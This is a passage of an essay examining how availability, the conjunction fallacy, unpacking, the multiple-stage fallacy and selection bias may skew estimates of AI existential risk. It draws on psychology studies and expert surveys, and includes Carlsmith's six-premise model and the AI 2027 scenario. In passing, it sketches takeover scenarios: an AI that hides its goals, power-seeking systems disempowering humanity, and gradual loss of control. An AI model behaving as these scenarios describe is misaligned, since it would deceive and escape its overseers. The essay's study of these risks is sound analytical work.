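If nothing settles which class is right, people are likely to use the cases they think of first. Psychologists call this shortcut availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) accepted in *Availability* that it often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads people when examples are memorable for other reasons, such as drama or publicity.

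The best-known study of its effect on risk estimates is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and said which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League's members chose strokes. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many.

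Another 74 students were told how many people died each year from one cause, either car accidents or electrocution, and estimated the deaths from 40 others. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The group told about car accidents guessed an average of 379 deaths a year from botulism, which killed about two people, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed 738,000. The students also tended to rate dramatic causes too high compared with quiet ones that were equally common. They thought murder killed almost as many people as strokes, though strokes killed 11 times as many. Their average guess for murder was still less than half the true figure, but they underestimated strokes even more.

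Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that press coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. Over 184 days, their local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many murders as suicides, although suicide was more common, and never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the count to two newspapers on opposite coasts. According to Slovic and colleagues, both printed about three times as many articles on murder as on disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People tended to judge a cause of death as more common the more the papers reported it, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 after allowing for the true death rates. Slovic and his colleagues warned that people's beliefs might instead influence the coverage, since newspapers may print what their readers already think is important.

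News coverage of causes of death is still disproportionate. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compared each main cause's share of deaths in the United States in 2023 with its share of media coverage. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) reports that murder caused less than 1% of these deaths but received 52% of Fox News's coverage of the main causes. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and received 4.1% of the coverage in the New York Times.

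The evidence that this coverage distorts people's estimates is much weaker. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched more than 800 articles for repetitions of the 1978 study and found two that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. In both countries, the media overreported dramatic deaths, but people did not overestimate them. When Pachur combined all three studies, the results were about seven times more probable if drama had no effect on estimates than if it had one. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their own friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates.

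So people may be better at discounting the news than psychologists had assumed. It is hard to say what this means for AI, because nobody knows anyone who died in an AI takeover. People might conclude that the risk is very small, or they might rely on news and films because they have nothing better. Pachur studied estimates of how often familiar things happen, and notes that the media may still affect how worried people are.

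People also tend to overlook possibilities that nobody mentions. In another experiment Slovic and colleagues describe, students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and estimated how often each was the cause. Some saw a version that left out several of the main reasons. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly. A reader who sees three historical analogies for AI may likewise give too little thought to the ones the writer left out.

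### The worst flood so far

Availability can make people complacent as well as fearful. In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates found that people who lived on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". He concluded that they took recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about, and had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened. Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and fall as memories fade.

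Yudkowsky applied this to human extinction, arguing that people may underestimate the risk because humanity has never experienced it. He also cited research on dams, which prevent the small floods that would remind people of the danger. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through causes so much damage that average yearly losses rise. If AI systems cause only small, manageable accidents for years, the public may come to see those as the worst AI can do.

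The comparison with floods is plausible but limited. Kates could say that residents were wrong because larger floods do occur, and geologists can estimate how often. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it is unclear whether judging its risk by the small accidents people remember is a bias or a fair guide.

### Killer robots on film

Fiction is the only plentiful source of vivid examples of AI catastrophe. ITIF thought that films make people more afraid of AI, and cited a 2015 survey in which 22% of American adults said they were afraid of it, more than said they were afraid of death. titotal suggests that people might overestimate the chance of an attack by AI because they have seen a film about a killer robot. Neither offers evidence that films influenced anyone's estimate.

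The most direct test comes from the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them. To bring killer robots to mind, half of the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, but this made no significant difference overall.

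People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been asked about the films. This fits availability, since people who have seen many such films have more to be reminded of. But people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may also differ from others in ways that affect their views on weapons. When participants explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. The survey also measured opposition to a weapon, and someone can oppose a weapon without thinking it likely to destroy humanity.

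Science fiction doesn't always make people more fearful. In *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues surveyed Americans about editing human genes and found that those who paid more attention to science fiction saw both greater risks and greater benefits. Other surveys have linked watching science fiction with support for AI.

Some people who worry about AI make the opposite complaint, that films make the danger look silly. Emilia Javorsky represents the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats to humanity. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she says that in the institute's early days of warning about AI, all its press coverage featured the Terminator. Readers who associate the risk with a time-travelling robot may well stop taking it seriously.

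The ITIF article is an example of this reaction, because it treats the resemblance between scientists' warnings and old stories as a reason to doubt the warnings. But one article isn't enough to tell how common the reaction is. To test this properly, researchers would give one group an article about AI risk with a picture of the Terminator and another group the same article without it, then ask both for their p(doom). The picture could raise some people's estimates and lower others', so the researchers would need to compare the spread of the answers as well as the average.

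## Does a detailed scenario seem more likely than it is?

A detailed scenario explains how an AI catastrophe could happen. For example, a company trains a powerful AI system, the system learns to hide its goals, the company ignores a warning, and eventually humans lose control. Each event can make the ending easier to believe, but it also makes the whole story less probable, because one more thing has to happen.

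### Linda and the bank

A coherent estimate never makes an event more probable than another event that includes it. One case of this is the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People who rate the pair as more probable than B alone commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

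Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The students who read the sketch had apparently judged by representativeness, the shortcut of treating resemblance as likelihood.

Experts made the same mistake in their own field. In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank having both symptoms as more likely than having partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the doctors who could compare the two made this mistake. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

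### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some of these answers may have been sensible given how people interpreted the question. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may assume that the shorter phrase means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "Probable" can mean "believable" in everyday speech, and the feminist bank teller is a more believable character. "And" is also ambiguous, since a discount for students and pensioners applies to people who are either.

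Tversky and Kahneman tested several of these explanations. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another problem, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set of a Wimbledon final and win the match than to lose the first set. The researchers then gave other people a list of possible results and asked which ones fitted each statement. Nearly all of these people understood "and win the match" to mean that Borg both lost the first set and won the match.

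A dice game avoided the disputed words. Students imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and bet on a sequence that might appear. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who could win $25 in real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

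Misunderstanding explains only some of the errors, and carelessness also explains some. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the Linda problem to students in California. Among students who worked alone, 58% made the error when there was no reward for the right answer, and 33% did when offered $4 for it. Among students who were offered the reward and could first discuss the problem in groups of three, only 10% did. Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics.

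Those results show that the 85% figure varies with the conditions of the experiment. However, the students who were offered $4 for the right answer had an advantage, because the researchers had told them that there was one. Nobody can offer that kind of reward to people forecasting an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster who reads one long scenario doesn't have the shorter statement to compare it with.

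### The invasion of Poland

An experiment on political forecasts is closer to that situation. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

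Each forecaster saw only one version. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this rules out one excuse for people's answers to the Linda problem, because forecasters who hadn't seen the invasion mentioned couldn't have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start with an easier question, which is how likely the powers would be to break off relations if there were an invasion. The answer is fairly high, and it may then act as an anchor and pull up the estimate for both events together. A story about AI could have the same effect. If it says that an AI system far more capable than people has escaped human control, disaster seems likely, and a reader may forget to allow for the chance that no such escape happens.

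But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the risk because the story was vivid, or the others may have underestimated it because they didn't think of Poland. If an invasion followed by a suspension had a 0.47% chance, a suspension of any kind had at least that chance, and the estimate from the group without the story was too low by a factor of three or more. Similarly, a reader whose p(doom) rises after reading a detailed scenario may have been swayed by its vividness or may have learned of a danger they had overlooked.

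### Imagining the outcome

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without a new story. In a study by the psychologist John Carroll, published in 1978, people imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Imagining the result taught them nothing about the candidates, so the effect is harder to justify than the one in Istanbul. The usual explanation is availability, because an outcome that someone has just pictured comes to mind easily.

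Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and his colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms raised students' estimates of their chance of catching the illness, while trying to imagine the obscure ones lowered those estimates.

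This makes the effect on estimates of AI risk hard to predict. An attack by armed robots is easy to picture, partly because of films, but a gradual loss of control to software that runs companies and governments is much harder. If Sherman's result carries over, people who try and fail to imagine the gradual loss may take that as a sign that it won't happen.

### Two questions about extinction

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides a rough test of this effect on AI researchers. The survey asked 1,321 researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or to take away its power in a way that is about as severe and lasting. It asked 661 different researchers for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. People could also use an obedient AI system to design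 a weapon that kills everyone. The second probability should therefore be lower, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

The medians make the difference between the two groups look larger than it was. Most people answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, so it jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives 10% or more. According to Grace and colleagues, 47% of those asked about AI advances gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of four percentage points or more about one time in ten.

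Another 655 researchers answered a third version of the question, which was again about AI advances but covered only the next 100 years. Of these, 41% gave at least 10%, which is lower than the 47% without a deadline, as it should be. Adding a deadline lowered the answers but adding a cause did not, which is what we would expect if a cause makes an event more believable and a deadline doesn't.

Still, this is weak evidence of a conjunction fallacy. No individual broke the rule, because each person answered only one of these questions. The question about control also mentions "future advanced AI systems", so some researchers may have assumed that such systems will exist, while those asked about "AI advances" may have allowed for the possibility that they won't. To test for the fallacy, AI Impacts could ask the same people both questions in random order, and state in both whether to assume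 that advanced AI arrives.

### Listing the possibilities

Another survey question, which went to nearly everyone, drew lower estimates. It asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% gave the worst outcome at least 10%. That share ought to have been higher than the earlier question's 47%, because an extremely bad outcome includes extinction and presumably much else, and assuming that advanced AI arrives should if anything raise the risk.

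The other four outcomes on the list may have caused the drop. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description gains support from whatever evidence it brings to mind. If H is the possibility in question and A is the alternative, then

judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A)

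A more detailed description usually brings more to mind. "Death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to find more support for it. Psychologists call listing specific cases in this way "unpacking". Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

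Suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 in someone's mind and "it doesn't" has a support of 19. The judged probability is 1/20, or 5%. If a questionnaire divides the catastrophe into takeover by AI, misuse by terrorists, war between AI-armed states and anything else, and the support for these adds up to 1.8, the judged probability rises to 1.8/20.8, or about 8.7%. If the questionnaire instead lists ways in which things could go well, and their support rises from 19 to 30, the judged probability falls to 1/31, or about 3.2%. The person has learned nothing new about AI in either case. The survey question with five outcomes, four of them not extremely bad, resembles the second case.

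Unpacking doesn't always work this way. Support theory implies that when exactly one of two possibilities must be true, people's probability estimates for the two should add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in their experiments, and proposed an extension of the theory to account for this.

The shorter question doesn't always get the more accurate answer. The mechanics who saw a diagram with several causes of car trouble missing gave too little weight to "all other problems", so a fuller list would have made them more accurate. But a list can also lead people to assign several percentage points to dangers that deserve a probability near zero. For car trouble, we can use repair records to check which error is larger, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophe.

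### Six steps or six paths

How someone arranges the possibilities can matter even more than how many there are. A catastrophe may require several steps, or there may be several paths to it, any one of which is enough. People multiply the chances of the steps to get the chance that all of them happen. For independent paths, people multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 1.

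| Arrangement | Chance of each | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all necessary | 90% | 0.9⁶ = 53% |
| Six steps, all necessary | 70% | 0.7⁶ = 12% |
| Six independent paths, any one sufficient | 5% | 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% |

Most people would call a 70% chance likely and a 5% chance unlikely. Yet an outcome that requires six independent steps, each with a 70% chance, is less probable than one that can come about through any of six independent paths, each with a 5% chance. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios mislead people because a story makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. They gave the example of a careful plan. Its success is easy to tell as a story, but its failure could have many possible causes, each too minor to make a story.

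The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the claim that one kind of catastrophe will happen by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
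| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
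| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and asked readers to hold it "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

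Modest changes to the estimates can produce a rise of that size. If each of the first five probabilities goes up by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, the product doubles. Someone who became certain of the first two premises and left the rest unchanged would also get about 10%. Underestimates compound too, so someone who puts each of six probabilities 10% below its correct value will end up with about half the correct product.

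### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks estimates built this way tend to be too low, and he named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's article on Donald Trump's "six stages of doom", which listed obstacles between Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination. A candidate with an even chance at each of six stages has less than a 2% chance of passing them all, but Trump won the nomination.

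Part of the problem is that the stages aren't independent. Suppose a bag contains either only red balls or only blue ones, with equal probability. The chance of drawing six red balls in a row is 1/2, not 1/64, because if the first ball is red, the rest must be too. Trump's early victories were similar evidence about his later chances. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith did. But Yudkowsky argues that people still don't change their minds enough when they only imagine those events. Someone who had seen AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage might put humanity's chance of stopping them much lower than 60%.

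He also thinks forecasters forget alternative routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If people are reluctant to go above 90% for anything, a sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

Carlsmith had anticipated these objections. He agreed that his figure was a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, a company might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two. To check whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises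 and had tried to make all his figures consistent.

He also pointed out that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong. His remaining doubt about the argument was that it felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman also replied, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had succeeded, and that he saw no other plausible route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model how high the probability had to be for him to sign up. He accepted that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that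 his first version had included too many categories for "other" problems.

Kaufman defended the method by comparing it to how companies often forecast sales: they estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase and multiply the results. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the final number. But those companies have usually watched many customers go through similar steps. Carlsmith had no such data for any of his premises, so the method's success in sales is weak evidence that it is accurate for AI.

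The dispute resumed over the book about superintelligence that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. A reviewer who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it is then able to defeat humanity. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. He thought the five stages left out other routes to the same outcome, including a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of power to AI that outcompetes people.

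The blogger had already answered this charge. He had conditioned each stage on the ones before it, and he thought AI differed from Trump's campaign because a candidate who wins the early contests will very probably win the later ones, whereas even if AI is misaligned, it is far from certain that everyone dies. He added that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities at all.

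Harms gave an example that supports this last point, though he meant it as a criticism. Suppose someone divides survival over the next 100 years into yearly stages and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The long chain makes the risk look larger because the forecaster chose survival as the outcome that needs every stage to succeed. So the number of stages doesn't by itself show whether an estimate is too high or too low. To show that, a critic has to identify a stage with the wrong probability or a route the forecaster left out.

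Researchers could still measure how much estimates depend on the way a question is divided and framed. They could randomly assign AI experts to estimate the probability of the same clearly defined catastrophe in one, three or six steps, and ask others to estimate the chance of avoiding it in the same number of steps. If the implied probabilities of catastrophe differ, at least some of these formats are distorting people's estimates. Repeating the exercise with events whose outcomes will be known within a year would help to show which ones.

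### A story with dates

*AI 2027* gives a much more detailed scenario than Carlsmith did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, stage by stage, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence while competing with China. In one of its two endings, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

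The chance that everything in such a story comes true is close to zero by the conjunction rule, and the authors didn't expect it to. They said their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later than the story's, and compared their work to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They believed that writing out a complete story brings up questions and connections that people miss in a general discussion, and that concrete predictions let readers check later who was right.

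This is a good defence of writing scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. The low probability of the whole story also isn't a strong objection to its general conclusion, since an equally detailed story in which AI turns out well would be just as unlikely to come true in full.

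The defence doesn't cover the effect on readers. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* has a clear picture of one route to disaster and may find it hard to imagine other routes, or the many ways the plot could fail at an early step. The second ending may limit this effect, because it makes readers picture survival too. An experiment could measure the effect by giving each person the story with the fatal ending, the story with the safe ending or a short summary of the argument without a plot, then asking everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date. If, compared with the summary group, readers of the fatal ending gave a higher probability and readers of the safe ending gave a lower one, that would suggest that the story they were given had influenced their estimates.

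## Do the biases make the risk look larger or smaller than it is?

A story about AI can raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk, depending on how the story ends. But people who use psychology to explain each other's views on AI usually consider only biases that push the estimate in one direction. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the arguments that speakers have made about AI risk. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe. Two attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to the status anxiety of men who feel threatened by a smarter machine.

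Some of these biases are well established in general, but researchers have tested very few of them on estimates of AI risk.

### Who gives the estimates?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection bias inflates estimates of the risk. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. People who think AI is that powerful can reasonably think it might go terribly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a different selection effect among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. If believing that AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe makes people more likely to take up forecasting, forecasters as a group will be unusually worried, even if each of them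 reasons carefully.

The essay has no data on how large either effect is, and selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, and Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that this career choice could lower AI researchers' estimates. A researcher who resigns over the danger, as Jacob Coxon did, also drops out of any later survey of the company's staff. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was about an eighth of the AI experts', so belonging to the forecasting community evidently doesn't require a large p(doom), though even that median could be too high.

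Narayanan and Kapoor also think a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to signal their identity and commitment. This is plausible, but a low p(doom) can serve the same purpose among people who find talk of doom embarrassing. Critch recalled that in 2018 it was very hard to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk from AI, because they were afraid of looking weird.

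People also judge danger by how others around them react. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room under a door. 75% of participants who were alone left to report it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Similarly, engineers with calm colleagues may underestimate the danger of AI, and safety researchers with alarmed colleagues may overestimate it. To test for signalling, researchers could randomly assign people to give their p(doom) either anonymously or in front of colleagues. If signalling matters, the public answers should be higher than the anonymous ones in safety groups, and perhaps lower in some engineering teams.

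Estimates can also agree because they have a common source. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered a question from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the 241 answers together are hardly better evidence than a single answer.

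In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom. That rule is defensible in politics, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high. Critch concentrated on underestimation instead, also for a practical reason. AI researchers were well funded and optimistic, so exaggerated fears didn't seem to be holding the field back.

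### Reasons to expect complacency

Critch's list of biases was about developers who have built a powerful system and must judge by intuition whether it is safe. Most published p(doom) figures instead come from people judging the whole future of AI. Some biases on the list are also better supported by evidence than others.

People under the illusion of control expect more success than the odds justify because they feel in charge. In an experiment Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Critch cited a 1996 review that combined 53 experiments on the illusion. But *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which being able to choose rarely made people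 feel more likely to win. That undermines the lottery experiment, though people may overestimate their control for other reasons. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers overestimate theirs.

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that one is less at risk than one's peers, for example of cancer or a car crash. Many studies have found it, but Harris and Hahn (2011) argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* that the usual test for it can give a positive result even when nobody is wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 people will get a disease, and a perfect test tells all 100 whether they will. Then 95 people will correctly say their risk is below average, so the group will look optimistic. Other psychologists maintain that the bias is real.

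The bias towards believing oneself safer than one's peers has little to do with extinction, which would kill everybody. It applies better to how developers judge their own systems, which they may think are safer than their competitors' systems. If every company thinks so, most of them must be wrong. But a developer could believe this and still have a high p(doom) if it assumes that a competitor will cause the catastrophe.

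Escalation of commitment, also called the sunk cost fallacy, means continuing with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological findings with more than 6,000 people, confirmed one version of this. People were keener to go to a football match in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free, though the effect was small. Critch also cited research suggesting that software teams are prone to escalation. A company that has spent billions on a model might therefore be slow to abandon it, but this would affect what the company does more directly than what its staff believe about the risk.

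The last of these biases, scope insensitivity, is a failure to respond in proportion to the size of a problem. Yudkowsky describes a survey in which people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In a study of drinking water, multiplying the number of deaths by 600 only quadrupled what people would pay. But the economist Richard Carson, whose 1997 review Critch cited, found many surveys in which people did offer more money for a larger benefit.

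These studies measure how much people care about an outcome, not how likely they think it is. Scope insensitivity can therefore explain why someone with a p(doom) of 10% does nothing about it, but not why someone else's p(doom) is 0.1%. Critch himself wrote that scope insensitivity could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Yudkowsky suspected that extinction also makes people think in a different way. He had heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thought they treated the end of the world as something from myths and films, where predictions need no expertise and a sad ending is a matter of taste. He called this only an anecdotal observation. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), most participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills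 80% of people, but more of them did when asked to consider the long-term future. This finding, too, concerns how bad extinction would be, not how probable it is. Thinking of extinction as a story might make it seem too probable just as easily as too improbable.

### The researchers who didn't answer

The best data on selection bias come from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because its organisers tried to measure it. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers and got answers from 15% of those they could reach. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something comparably bad overstates how worried the field is.

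The organisers tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. AI Impacts also calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question.

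No such calculation can show what the 85% who didn't respond think. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on what the non-respondents believe, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%. A moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would therefore be enough to lower the headline figure, although it wouldn't eliminate the concern.

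One survey question gives some idea of whether the difference is that large. It asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most talked about it a few times, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey out of worry. Their median estimate for extinction or something comparably bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, but the median for all respondents doesn't depend on them.

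This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, and it comes from estimates of AI risk rather than from an analogy. But although people who had thought little about the subject also chose to take part, we can't infer from their answers what researchers who stayed away because they find the subject silly would have said. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face didn't take part simply because she doesn't usually answer e-mails from strangers who want her to do more work.

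It is unclear how many people are like Dietterich. According to AI Impacts, only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering any. In 2024 it asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and two of the twelve who replied objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

Mitchell guessed correctly that senior researchers would be underrepresented. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to answer as the average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, whose respondents had published less or been cited less than those who didn't reply. Most such characteristics had little to do with people's views on AI, but where they had studied was an exception. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave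 a median of 10% for extinction or something comparably bad, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so correcting for the lower response rate there would raise the overall estimate.

Comparisons of this kind cover only what researchers can look up, so they miss characteristics such as impatience with talk of doom. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, acknowledges that such comparisons can't rule out bias from unmeasured characteristics.

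The evidence about people who had thought more is also inconsistent. In an early version of the 2023 paper, one table shows 71% of them giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while another puts their median at 5%. These figures can't both be right, because if 71% of the group answered above 10%, the median must be above 10% too.

### Does knowing more make experts more worried?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of what experts know about AI safety. Field sent it to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field didn't ask them for a p(doom).

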